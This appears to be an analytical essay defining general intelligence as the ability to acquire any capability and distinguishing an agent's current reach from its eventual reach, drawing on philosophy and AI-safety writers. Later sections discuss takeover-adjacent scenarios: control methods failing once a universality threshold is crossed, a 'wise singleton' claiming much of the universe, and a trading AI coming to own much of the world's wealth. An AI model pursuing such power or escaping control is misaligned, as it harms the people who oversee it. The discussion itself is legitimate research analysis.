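# General intelligence as the ability to acquire any capability, and how it differs from what an agent can do now

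## Having a skill, being able to learn it, and being in a position to use it

General intelligence is whatever lets one mind handle many different kinds of problems when another can handle only a few. Psychologists have argued about it for over a century, mostly to compare people. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers borrowed the term to compare animals and machines as well, but they have never agreed on what it means. Some define it by the range of tasks a system can already do, others by how efficiently the system learns new ones, and a few sceptics deny that any mind has it. Another definition is the ability to acquire any capability, given enough time.

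For this last definition, a capability is the ability to bring about a stated kind of result reliably under stated conditions. "Reliably" excludes luck. Someone who throws a die and gets a six was, in a weak sense, able to get a six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) credits the philosopher Alfred Mele with distinguishing this "simple" ability from an "intentional" one, where the agent has some control over the result. The conditions matter because a translator who is excellent with a printed page may be useless on a bad phone line.

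Even with luck excluded, "can" is ambiguous. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and racquet can serve. If she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she can still serve in the sense that she has the skill, but she has no opportunity to use it. The encyclopedia calls the skill alone a general ability, and the skill together with the opportunity a specific ability. Her neighbour, who has never held a racquet, can't serve in either sense, but he is fit and has a free summer, so he could learn to.

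We can ask three questions about any agent: what it can do, what it could learn to do, and what its situation lets it affect. A "general ability" is a skill considered apart from the agent's current situation, and it can be as narrow as a player's ability to serve. Philosophers disagree about which kind of ability to define in terms of the other. One proposal defines a specific ability as a general ability plus an opportunity, while another defines a general ability as having the specific ability across some range of circumstances. On either account, an agent can have a skill without the opportunity to use it.

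Political philosophy makes much the same division. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) distinguishes three kinds of capability in order to say what a decent society owes its members. "Basic capabilities" are the innate faculties that make training possible, "internal capabilities" are the trained states of a person, and "combined capabilities" are those trained states together with the political, social and economic conditions for using them. A government that educates people to speak about politics and then silences them has produced internal capabilities but blocked the combined ones. Nussbaum also describes the reverse failure, in which some Indian states allow anyone to take part in politics but do terribly at providing the schooling and health care that would enable poor people to do so.

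Nussbaum does not think the boundaries are sharp. People usually acquire an internal capability by doing the thing, and they may lose it when they get no chance to do it. By the time a baby is born, its mother's nutrition has already affected even its basic capabilities. The three questions are still distinct, but their answers are unlikely to be independent, because an agent's situation affects what it can learn as well as what it can do with what it has learned. The tennis player's neighbour, for example, will not learn to play if there is no court within reach.

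An agent's *current reach* is what it can bring about with the skills, tools, position and resources it has now. This is close to Nussbaum's combined capabilities. An agent's *eventual reach* is what it could bring about after learning, gathering resources, or building tools and successors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same distinction for cognitive abilities, using the terms "direct" and "indirect" reach.

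### Two kinds of potential knower

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguished having a skill from being able to acquire one by describing three senses in which someone can be called "a knower". Any human being is a potential knower of grammar, because humans are able to learn it. Someone who has studied grammar is also a potential knower while she is thinking about something else, but she can use her knowledge whenever she likes unless something external prevents her. Someone who is using that knowledge now, to recognise a particular letter A, is an actual knower.

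The classicist Burnyeat describes this as a "triple scheme" of first potentiality, second potentiality and exercise, and adds that "grammar" in Aristotle's day ordinarily meant literacy. A baby has first potentiality for reading, while a literate woman who is asleep has second potentiality. Aristotle himself compares this to the different senses in which a boy and a grown man are each potentially a general.

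The two steps in Aristotle's scheme differ in whether they replace the agent's earlier state. Learning replaces ignorance with knowledge, as warmth replaces cold. Using knowledge preserves it, and Aristotle thinks it odd to say that a builder is "altered" by building. This suggests a rough test for telling learning from performance: whether the agent can do something afterward that it couldn't do before. The test is only rough because one activity can be both. Burnyeat points to Aristotle's remark elsewhere that apprentices learn to build by building, before they have the master's finished skill.

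Aristotle brings in the agent's situation when he discusses perception. Animals are born with their senses already at second potentiality, so they don't have to learn to see, but they do need something to look at. Aristotle says that a man can exercise his knowledge when he wishes, but can sense an object only when it is present. He extends this requirement to knowledge of perceptible things, which includes most practical skills. A builder without bricks, like the tennis player without a racquet, has the skill but can't use it.

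The philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *The Origin of the Soul*, one of the Gifford Lectures, used first potentiality to define the mind as the capacity to acquire intellectual abilities. Knowing English is one such ability, exercised in speaking, reading and understanding. A baby doesn't know English yet, but it has a mind because it has the capacity to learn it. Kenny calls this "a capacity for capacities". In *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, Kenny (2013) calls it a "second-order ability", meaning an ability to acquire further abilities.

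Kenny's definition is narrower than the one about acquiring any capability, because he uses "intellectual" to mean working with symbols. He sets no time limit for acquiring an ability, and he leaves the range of symbolic activities open, since nobody can list in advance the kinds that people will invent. He also excludes computers, arguing that people give the symbols their meaning and the machines do not. One could drop this extra condition and still keep the idea of a capacity to acquire capacities.

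The biologist C. H. Waddington, who was on the panel, thought that talk of capacities was as empty as saying opium sends people to sleep because it has the power to do so. Early in his career, the standard explanation for why part of an embryo becomes the nervous system was that it had a "neurogenic potency", and he had spent years getting people to look instead for the genes that switch on. Kenny conceded that such statements carry no scientific information, but argued that they distinguish three things which investigators then have to correlate: the capacity, its exercise, and its vehicle, which is the part or feature that gives the possessor the capacity. Whisky has the capacity to intoxicate even while it sits in the bottle, the drinker's stupor is the exercise of that capacity, and the alcohol is its vehicle.

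Waddington's complaint has some force against any definition of intelligence by what an agent could acquire. Saying that a system has a second-order ability doesn't explain how it learns. But it does direct investigators to episodes of learning (the exercise of the ability) and to the mechanism that makes them possible (its vehicle). A list of the system's current skills is weaker evidence, because the system may have learned them or its makers may have built them in.

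### What about seventy definitions name

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) contains eighteen definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, thirty-five from psychologists, and eighteen from AI researchers. They believed it was the largest such collection. Some of the definitions describe intelligence as performance. Marvin Minsky's is "the ability to solve hard problems", and John Horst's is successful, goal-achieving performance in a complicated environment. Others describe it as learning or adaptation. Roger Schank defines it as getting better over time, and the psychologist Herbert Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity", which is nearly Kenny's formula. Peter Voss's definition, "the ability to learn anything", is the closest to the definition by acquisition. A few combine the two approaches, such as V. A. C.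 Henmon's, which is the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge possessed.

All eighteen of the dictionary and group definitions in Legg and Hutter's list mention learning, acquiring, adapting or profiting from experience, but only seven of the eighteen from AI researchers do. In a couple of those seven, "adaptive" may only mean well suited to the circumstances. Legg and Hutter do not sort the list this way themselves. One plausible reason for the difference is that people who build systems want something they can score, and performance is easier to score than a capacity to improve.

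Legg and Hutter concluded from the collection that most of the definitions share three features: an agent interacting with an environment, success at some goal, and adjustment to different goals and environments. They summarize intelligence as something that "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat learning as implicit in this summary, since an agent would need it to succeed so widely. Whether it is implicit depends on how wide the range is, because designers who know all the environments beforehand can build the answers in. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), similarly argues that a system can solve a great many problems without learning, because programmers can tell it how. Xu prefers to call intelligence a "meta-capability", the learning that produces particular problem-solving skills.

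In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) argue against relying wholly on adaptation to define intelligence. They are responding to the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. They think this definition leaves out some creatures most people would call intelligent. Bees navigate by landmarks, by the sun, by the polarisation of light on overcast days, and by keeping track of their own movement, so they rarely lack a way to find their way. Crosby and Shevlin call an agent like this a Resilient Expert. Their Fragile Genius is a composer of extraordinary symphonies who cannot reliably feed or clothe himself. He copes badly with shortage, so what he can do now depends almost entirely on other people's help. They add that most modern humans are Fragile Geniuses, unable to cope without the culture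 and technology around them. They propose keeping adaptation central to the definition but giving somewhat more weight to success at complex tasks.

### Agents, environments and programs

Some of these words have exact meanings in formal treatments. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as a person or a chess program. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations. The chess program's environment is the board, the rules and the opponent.

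The formal models represent a goal as a reward, a number that the environment returns along with an observation. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible. A chess environment might give 1 for a win, ½ for a draw, and 0 otherwise.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine once a description of that machine is on its tape. A laptop approximates a universal Turing machine, lacking only the unlimited tape, so the same hardware can run a chess program or a tax program.

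The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine. For an object $x$ and a machine $U$, with $|p|$ for the length of a program $p$,

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a very short program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far more possible records than short programs. Fewer than one such record in a million can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the record. Legg and Hutter use this measure of complexity in their formula for universal intelligence to give simpler environments more weight.

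### Four agents

The first agent is an ordinary chess engine, a finished program that looks ahead through possible moves, scores the resulting positions, and picks the most promising move. It plays better than any human, but it learns nothing from its games, so after a loss it will play the same way again. It cannot play draughts because it has no representation of a draughts position and no means of acquiring one. It can act only within a chess game, and even there someone has to relay the moves.

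An untrained adult can walk, talk, read, cook a meal and find the way home, but she cannot perform surgery, speak Finnish or play the violin. She could learn a good deal of any of these with months or years of teaching and practice, and what she learns will stay with her and help her learn other things. Her learning is limited because she tires, forgets and has only one lifetime. What she can do with her skills depends on money, tools, other people and the law.

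A program can also solve a problem by searching through every possible program, provided it has a test that recognises a correct answer. Some programs run for ever, so it can't wait for each to finish. Instead, it orders them from shortest to longest and runs the first for one step, then the first two for one step each, then the first three, and so on, testing every output. Given 8,051 and a test that accepts two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, it will eventually report 83 and 97. The search will find an answer if any program produces one that passes the test, but each extra bit of program length doubles the number of candidates.

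When it starts, it can do nothing except this search. What it gains depends on the test. If the test covers only the product of 83 and 97, a program that just prints those two numbers will pass. To find a method for factoring numbers, the search needs a test that covers many numbers, and even then passing shows only that the program works on those numbers. The simplest version of the search carries nothing over to the next problem unless someone adds a store for programs that worked.

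The last agent is a language model whose training is over, so its weights no longer change. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model turns the text it receives into further text. Such a model can translate, explain, write computer code and answer questions in many subjects, and if its operators connect it to tools, it can run programs or search the web. It can also use information that it first encounters in its input. If someone gives it the rules of an invented game, for example, it may play passably for as long as the rules stay in the input. Once the rules are gone, the model is the same as it was before. A file of notes added to the input at the start of each session can carry the rules forward without changing the weights.

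## The definition: able to acquire any capability, given enough time

A child who can learn any human language has a second-order ability, though a narrow one if languages are all it can learn. The acquisition definition has no such limit. Take an agent $A$ and a class of capabilities $C$. The agent is generally intelligent, relative to $C$, if for every capability in $C$ there is some finite time after which it would have that capability, supposing it set out to get it:

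$$\forall c \in C \;\; \exists\, t_c < \infty :\; A \text{ has } c \text{ after working on it for time } t_c .$$

Here $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is some". *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) gives nearly the same definition in words: the ability to learn and use skills in every domain, "given sufficient time and information".

The formula applies to each capability separately, so a woman who could become a surgeon, a concert violinist or a court interpreter satisfies it for all three, even if no life is long enough for more than one of them. An agent that has every capability in $C$ from the start, with every $t_c$ equal to zero, also satisfies the formula, even if it never learns anything. This case matters only if $C$ is small enough for designers to build in every capability.

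Two people can accept the definition and still disagree about which agents satisfy it. They may have different classes of capabilities in mind, allow the agent different kinds of help, or require different guarantees of success, and one may insist on a deadline.

### Which capabilities

One candidate for $C$ is everything computable, meaning everything that some Turing machine would eventually compute. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, chose this class when he defended the generality of brains and AI models in December 2025. It includes calculations that would take longer than the Sun will last. It also includes calculations that need more storage than any particular brain or computer has, so only an agent whose memory can grow could meet the definition.

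An example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky shows how far "computable" is from "possible in practice". Someone picks a long random string and publishes its hash, a value that is quick to compute from the string but, if the hash function is secure, practically impossible to reverse. Finding a string with that hash is a computable problem, because trying every string in turn must eventually succeed, but no agent that fits inside the physical universe would finish the search. A two-line program that already contains the string, however, can output it immediately.

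That program is a problem if $C$ includes everything physically possible. Giving the answer is physically possible, because the program does it, but a general learner could acquire that capability only by looking inside the program or manipulating it into outputting the string. One could restrict $C$ to capabilities that some learner could acquire from scratch. The definition would then compare the learner being assessed with all other possible learners.

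According to the online notes *David Deutsch*, the physicist claims that everything the laws of physics don't forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. That condition covers cases like the hash, where the right knowledge is the string itself. The example therefore doesn't refute his claim, but the claim doesn't help anyone find the string.

The least demanding class is everything humans can do, and it is the only one anybody could hope to test. Even so, most humans may be unable to acquire all of it. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, remarks that people generally credit Newton and Einstein with seeing things that others couldn't, "no matter how long they took". If that is right, most humans don't meet a definition that people introduced to describe human intelligence.

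### Help, luck and deadlines

A blank laptop acquires whatever program someone installs on it. If that counted as acquiring a capability, every computer would be generally intelligent, so the definition has to exclude cases where somebody else does all the work. It still has to allow some help, because pupils learn with help from teachers. Early AI programs also depended on their makers. According to Hall, those that learned from experience could not learn outside an area their makers had laid out for them, and the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

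Bakshi's version of the definition allows the agent to have information, and Deutsch's allows more. According to a Fourmilab review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), humans can in principle explain everything, either by persisting or by building what they need, including scientific instruments, computers and perhaps descendants cleverer than themselves. Allowing descendants makes the definition very broad. The same review traces the human brain back through some four billion years of evolution to an ancestral cell, so that cell would also count as generally intelligent unless the definition requires the agent to design its successors on purpose.

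People also disagree about agents that can change their own workings. Yudkowsky thinks a machine able to rewrite its code might be more general than humans, because it could give itself algorithms made for programming, while human programmers use brains that evolved on the savanna. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, thinks humans already have the fully general algorithm and merely lack access to some regions of their own minds. He imagines an AI that can write itself any new skill, paired with an overseer AI that deletes perfect Python programming whenever the first AI acquires it. He considers the combined system less general than the first AI alone, even though the first AI's algorithm is still fully general. The acquisition definition applies to whole agents, so the pair fails it for Python, regardless of the first AI's algorithm.

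Then there is luck. Suppose an agent learns by trial and error, and each attempt at some skill has a 1% chance of succeeding. No number of attempts makes success certain, but 300 of them give it about a 95% chance, and further attempts push that as close to certainty as anyone likes. It seems fair to ask for no more than this: for any probability short of 1, there is a time by which the agent has the capability with at least that probability. But even this can fail when mistakes are permanent. If each attempt also has a 1% chance of killing the agent, its chance of ever succeeding is

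$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.01} = \frac{1}{2},$$

and more time does nothing to raise it. A flight simulator does raise it, by making crashes harmless, so what counts as allowable help affects this choice as well.

Nothing in the formula so far requires a single deadline. Consider the capabilities of reciting the first $n$ digits of π from memory, one for each whole number $n$. An agent that memorises a digit a minute will get each of them in $n$ minutes, but no deadline is long enough for them all. A stronger definition puts the time first:

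$$\exists\, T < \infty \;\; \forall c \in C :\; A \text{ has } c \text{ after working on it for time } T .$$

For a finite class of capabilities, the two definitions agree as long as the agent keeps what it learns, because $T$ can be the longest time needed for any one capability. But that $T$ might be ten million years, so a definition that bears on what an agent will really do has to set a specific $T$, such as the length of a working life.

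Hall separates speed from the question of what an agent could ever learn. He imagines a human-level AI running a thousand times faster than a person. It would finish a college course in ten minutes and produce a human's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. He admits it is hard not to think of such a mind as strictly more powerful than ours. But the acquisition definition sets no time limit, so it gives this AI the same general intelligence as the same program running at human speed.

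### Why not list the skills instead

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, discussed his aims on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. The interviewer said OpenAI's charter defined AGI as a system that can do every job. He described Sutskever's proposal instead as "a mind that can learn to do every single job" (quoted by the Marketing AI Institute). An employer would put such a system to work like a new recruit, and it would learn on the job.

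In *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, Ojha reports that Sutskever compares such a learner to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", which starts out knowing little but has an enormous capacity to grow. Copies in different jobs could learn thousands of skills at the same time and pool them. No single copy would have to learn everything, which would avoid the problem of the surgeon who has no time left for the violin. Sutskever thought such a learner was 5 to 20 years away.

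A fifteen-year-old would fail nearly every professional exam. If intelligence were scored on a list of professional skills, she would rank below a program that can only fill in tax returns, and most people would say that ranking was wrong. Under the acquisition definition, she is more intelligent than the program because of what she could learn to do.

Lists of capabilities also go out of date. A list from 1900 would not have included writing software, but people learned to do it once computers existed. Yudkowsky similarly says an artificial general intelligence should be able to learn domains it knew nothing about when its makers switched it on.

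He also objects to lists that copy human abilities. Humans are good at walking, throwing stones and outwitting each other because evolution gave them special equipment for it, and a mind without that equipment might still be general. A mind could even be weaker than a human's overall and still be highly general. He therefore thinks people should stop using "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level AI" interchangeably.

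The drawback is that nobody can finish checking whether a system meets this definition, as an examiner could with a list of tasks. A system that hasn't learned Finnish after a year might learn it after two, so without a deadline, no failure proves that the system can't learn something.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, objects to the whole approach. He grants that general intelligence works as a "meta-capability" for acquiring other capabilities. But he thinks that calling a system intelligent is a judgement on how it copes with particular situations, and makes no sense apart from them. His objection counts against anyone who uses the definition without saying what help and time the agent gets. Specifying these (a patient teacher, a library, three years) puts a good part of the situation into the definition and leaves much less to disagree with Klotz about.

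### Hives, dams and power stations

Yudkowsky begins his case for general intelligence by comparing humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two species share most of their DNA, but humans learn an immense variety of things that no chimpanzee does.

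Natural selection can't have prepared them for each of these separately, because no human ancestor left more children by being good at metallurgy or nuclear physics. Selection favored skill at tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the brains that evolved for those tasks can also design a nuclear power station. Yudkowsky concludes that tasks which look unrelated must require much of the same mental work.

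He suggests that an ancient Greek would have seen nothing in common between captaining a ship and working at a forge. Someone who knew a little about the brain might notice that both involve correcting movements as they happen and building long plans out of shorter ones. If such tasks had nothing in common, it would be a strange coincidence that humans are better than other primates at all of them.

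This is good evidence for a broad second-order ability but weak evidence for an ability to acquire *any* capability, since a list of human achievements includes only things humans managed to do. Yudkowsky claims only that human intelligence applies far more widely than a chimpanzee's. He says that humans are not perfectly general and find walking easier to learn than calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier.

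It is also uncertain how much of the difference lies in the individual brain. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that humans stand out because they copy one another accurately enough for knowledge to accumulate over generations. A person who grew up alone on an island would not build a power station or a very good dam.

### Universal explainers

Deutsch argues for the "any" in this definition. He calls people "universal explainers" and thinks there is only one kind of them. As *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* lays it out, his argument begins with the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out any computation. Deutsch takes this to cover the physical world, so that a computer program can emulate whatever a physical object does. A person can follow a program too, limited only by memory and speed, and people can add to both, for instance with notebooks.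 So there can't be a superior kind of mind whose thoughts we are in principle unable to understand, because we could always emulate it. Deutsch also claims that the right knowledge is enough to do anything physics permits. Together, these claims imply that a universal explainer can eventually *do* anything physically possible as well as understand it.

DYEL's *Universal explainers* gives the weaker version of the conclusion, that any human mind with enough time and the right knowledge can understand or create any explanation that any other human mind can. Even this version contradicts Hall's remark about Newton and Einstein. The Fourmilab review gives the stronger version, that humans can in principle explain everything.

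The weak step is the one from following a program to understanding something. A clerk who knows no mathematics can check a long proof by comparing each line with a table of permitted moves, without understanding why the theorem is true. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it can't explain much unless someone has written a program to do that. Universality in Turing's sense means that for every computable task there is a program the machine could run, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine, or a person, could find that program.

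Hall offers some evidence that people find ways around their limits. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional object, but people learn other ways to represent one, predict its properties correctly, and improve with practice. He says many of us feel like slow Turing machines with short tapes. He also raises the obvious objection that we may fail to notice our limits for the same reason that we have them, and notes that many people reach a limit in mathematics or music.

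In the thread *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, Ruthenis argues that if human minds were not fully general, we should see octopuses carrying out successful plans that we could not make sense of, and a universe full of processes that we could not understand even in principle. We see neither. But a regularity too complex for any human to grasp would probably look like noise to us, and we see plenty of noise.

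Hall thinks the strongest case for universality comes from science. An individual scientist has a poor memory, gets old and dies, while the scientific community keeps its results and occasionally replaces its basic assumptions, with no obvious upper limit on what it could learn. He adds that if someone can build a machine as intelligent as a human, someone can build one that emulates the whole community. That may well be so, but the argument then attributes universality to the community rather than to the individual.

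Deutsch also gives the group a large role. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he thinks the jump to universality happened in open societies, where people could criticise received ideas, and he contrasts Athens with Sparta. Under the acquisition definition, other people's criticism is a kind of help, and a Spartan with the same brain as an Athenian would have had much less of it.

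### Getting stuck and carrying on

More time doesn't help a learner that has stopped improving. Hall describes a series of AI programs that worked well at first and then stalled, the most famous being Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko. After decades of such failures, many researchers concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and they called the hope for one "the bootstrap fallacy". Chimpanzees get stuck too. Hall writes that no chimpanzee will ever build an AI, even one at a chimpanzee's level, however long it works.

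Hall asks whether there is a level of ability above which a learner never gets stuck. He compares such a learner to a young reptile that keeps growing all its life. The small animal takes smaller bites than a large one, but given enough time it could eat all the same food.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls this level the universality threshold. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he contrasts thought processes that stall, however long they run, with others that keep improving themselves and designing successors until they reach arbitrarily high levels of capability. This differs slightly from the acquisition definition, because a program could keep getting better at chess forever and never learn draughts. The two properties are equivalent only if the improvement spreads to everything in $C$.

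### Would anyone notice the crossing?

Ruthenis thinks the threshold is sharp and that crossing it will change everything. He thinks general intelligence is like Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation. A system either has it or lacks it, and a system that narrowly lacks it can't do some things that every Turing-complete system can. People can form an idea of any mathematical object, and they can group many details into a new object with its own rules, as when they think about a market instead of thousands of traders. If everything in the world has some mathematical description, no environment is beyond them in principle.

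In the discussion under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he adds that besides building such objects, the system needs an algorithm that can use any of them to solve problems.

Ruthenis thought that the language models of 2023 fell below the threshold for general intelligence. When a model was told that a made-up word, "vulpnftj", equals −1 and was asked for 3 plus vulpnftj, it correctly answered 2. By his account, it put the new word into a ready-made template for variables. He suspected that the models did everything this way, with templates so numerous and abstract that testers could hardly find a problem outside them. This makes his view hard to test. If a model learns a new game, it may be using templates from similar games, and Ruthenis admits that a weak general intelligence and a very good collection of templates look much alike from the outside.

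He doesn't expect an instant transformation either. Humans had modern brains for many thousands of years before they had cities. In a machine, the general component might start out with little computing power, and older habits might override it most of the time. He fears the period after the general component takes over, when capabilities would rise sharply and the methods that had controlled the earlier system would stop working.

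Christiano accepts that there is a threshold but doesn't expect such an abrupt change. He argues that developers want useful systems, so if universality is very useful, they will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it as soon as they can. It will therefore appear first in systems that are weak in other ways. He gives little weight to the gap between chimpanzees and humans because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness.

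He goes further and says that people could probably already build universal AIs, which would learn on their own and reach arbitrarily high capability given enough time. He thinks nobody does this because the AIs would be extremely slow and universality adds little to performance. He doesn't argue for this claim in the essay, saying that the argument is too complicated to give and that his case doesn't depend on it. If he was right, people could have built an AI that met the acquisition definition in 2018, but it wouldn't have been worth running.

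Turing-completeness may be a better model for Christiano's view than for Ruthenis's. One reader replied to Ruthenis that the bar for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell changes colour according to itself and its two neighbours, is Turing-complete but impractical for everyday computing. AI might have crossed the equivalent threshold with the neural networks of the mid-1990s. The same reader pointed out that planning, strategic games and language had each seemed to need a general core until people built systems that managed without one. A yes-or-no property can also depend on quantities that rise smoothly. For example, a system's learned rules might become slightly more general every month until they are general enough.

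Yudkowsky replies that smooth causes can have abrupt effects, and gives nuclear fission as an example. If each neutron in a pile of uranium releases slightly less than one more on average (he uses 0.999), the reaction dies out, and if it releases slightly more than one (1.001), the reaction grows. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, also uses this example.

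At 1.001 the number of neutrons doubles in about 700 generations, which is quick in a reactor because a generation lasts a small fraction of a second. A machine that improves itself by 0.1% per round also needs about 700 rounds to double its ability. That takes about a month if a round lasts an hour, but about seven centuries if a round lasts a year, as it might in one of Christiano's slow universal systems.

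## What an agent can affect now and what it could come to affect

Suppose an exceptionally intelligent woman is serving a long prison sentence and has access to a good library. In ten years she could learn Finnish, organic chemistry and most of what a law degree covers. Under the acquisition definition, she is as intelligent as she would be if she were free and had the same books and time. But this afternoon she can do little more than rearrange her cell, talk to a guard and write a letter that prison staff will read before sending.

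A protective relay on a power grid is the opposite case. This automatic switch measures the frequency of the current and disconnects a district when the frequency falls below a set value, to keep the rest of the network running. It can cut power to a hundred thousand people in under a second, but it learns nothing from doing so and would apply the same rule if engineers moved it to another network.

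The relay has the larger current reach, although it has no general intelligence and, left to itself, will never be able to do more than it does now. The prisoner's eventual reach could be far larger than the relay's, but it depends on the length of her sentence as well as on her mind. If she gets out after ten years, she can practise law or run a laboratory, whereas she may learn just as much but affect very little if she is never released.

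### Fast minds, large groups and better minds

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in many very general areas of thought, and describes three forms it could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, as a company or a scientific field does. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

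These forms are good at different tasks, so they differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one. A collective does better when the work splits into parts its members can do at the same time. Speed and numbers may not help much if the task needs an idea no human would have.

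Bostrom nevertheless thinks that all three have the same *indirect* reach, because any of them "could, over time, develop the technology necessary to create any of the others". A fast mind could get through centuries of research on how minds work and then build a better one. If the better mind proves some theorem, that theorem was within the fast mind's indirect reach from the start.

Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes that sentence and calls it an odd conclusion. He argues that speed and quality are independent, so there is no reason to expect a vastly faster intelligence to make leaps in quality, or the reverse. Processors have become enormously faster, but in his view this did not by itself make AI better. He attributes the improvements to better theories and algorithms, and to larger machines that could carry out computations people had thought of long before. The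 human brain, meanwhile, is extraordinarily slow by electronic standards.

Bostrom's speed superintelligence already thinks as well as a human does, and he expects it to improve things by doing research, so this reply works less well against him than against a claim that speed alone could make a pocket calculator wise. Wilks's own history fits Bostrom's view quite well, because people came up with those better theories and algorithms by thinking. If they had thought a thousand times faster, they would presumably have needed less time.

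Wilks is more convincing when he points out that speeding up a mind doesn't speed up the hands. He imagines looking through a phone directory with a superfast mind but hands that turn the pages at normal speed. Research has a similar limit. If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, a mind that runs a thousand times faster finishes the thinking in a little over three days. It still waits a year for the experiments, so the project goes only about ten times faster.

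A more basic gap in Bostrom's argument is that human-quality thinking might not be good enough to design a better kind of mind. Some learners stop improving at some point, however long they run, and speeding them up only gets them to that point sooner. So the claim that all three forms have the same indirect reach assumes that each starts above what Christiano calls the universality threshold.

Large groups have problems too. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted the significant advances in science and technology on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about the same factor, which would mean the extra scientists added almost nothing to the total. He blamed bad organisation, since scientists can't keep up with most of what their colleagues produce.

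He hadn't put his data online. Another commenter, who did experiments on graphene, offered a different explanation, that the easy discoveries were gone. The first experiment in that field, which won a Nobel Prize, involved putting a sheet of carbon on a surface and attaching some wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking two such sheets with a layer of boron nitride between them, placing wires at exact points, and then destroying the surface underneath. If either explanation is right, a collective superintelligence could grow very large and still take a long time to build anything better than itself.

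Bostrom's claim therefore holds only over long periods, if at all. A fast mind, a large group and a better mind might achieve quite different things in a month. Over a thousand years those differences might disappear, provided all three have laboratories and factories. A fast mind in the prisoner's position, with only books and a pencil, could design better minds but could not build them.

### When patience would be enough

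Bostrom also describes how capable an agent has to be for its eventual reach to become enormous. He calls this level the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". According to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, a set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton here is an agent with no opponents and no internal conflicts, and it is wise if it is patient and careful about anything that could destroy it.

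Bostrom thinks the threshold is low enough that human intelligence already exceeds it. He estimates that the matter and energy humans might eventually get by colonising space would support at least $10^{85}$ computational operations, enough to simulate $10^{58}$ human lives. The blog post *can catch up growth take us to stars* (2012) considers how far our capacities would increase if humanity were stuck with roughly its current technology, but had long enough for population growth and competition to push existing methods to their limits. This approach doesn't require guessing at future inventions.

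Humans are neither wise nor a singleton, so we can't use the threshold to predict what they will do. It describes what their capabilities would be enough for if nothing opposed them and they made no fatal mistakes, which are very large assumptions. Some readers of the chapter worried about an AI that only trades shares, but does it so well that it ends up owning a large part of the world's wealth. One of them replied that people would close the stock markets for good before they let a single trader become that dominant, and that anyone who still wanted shares would have to turn up in person and sign on paper. If he is right, the AI's trading skill would eventually let it affect a great deal in a world where nobody reacted, but much less in this one.

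*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points to the spectacular results of a fairly small increase in brain size when humans appeared. Davis replies that a much larger increase earlier, in our ancestors, had no such effect. Bostrom compares the difference between a superintelligence and a human to that between a human and a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if the right comparison were an elephant and a mouse.

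Davis's point about earlier brains is consistent with a threshold, because growth below a threshold is supposed to achieve very little, but it does count against assuming that reach will keep jumping *above* the threshold. If humans can already get the whole accessible universe by being patient, a cleverer agent can't get much more. It could get there sooner, or succeed against opposition, but the existence of a threshold isn't evidence for or against either.

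An agent can also be above the threshold without being generally intelligent. According to the summary, some skill sets strong in only a few narrow areas would be enough. An AI that was excellent at AI research and poor at everything else might use that skill to give itself others, such as social skills.

### Counting the places an agent could end up

Researchers have also tried to measure reach. The simplest method is to count the states that an agent could bring about with some sequence of $n$ actions, where $n$ is called the horizon. A state is a complete description of how things stand at one moment. A larger count means that more futures are open to the agent.

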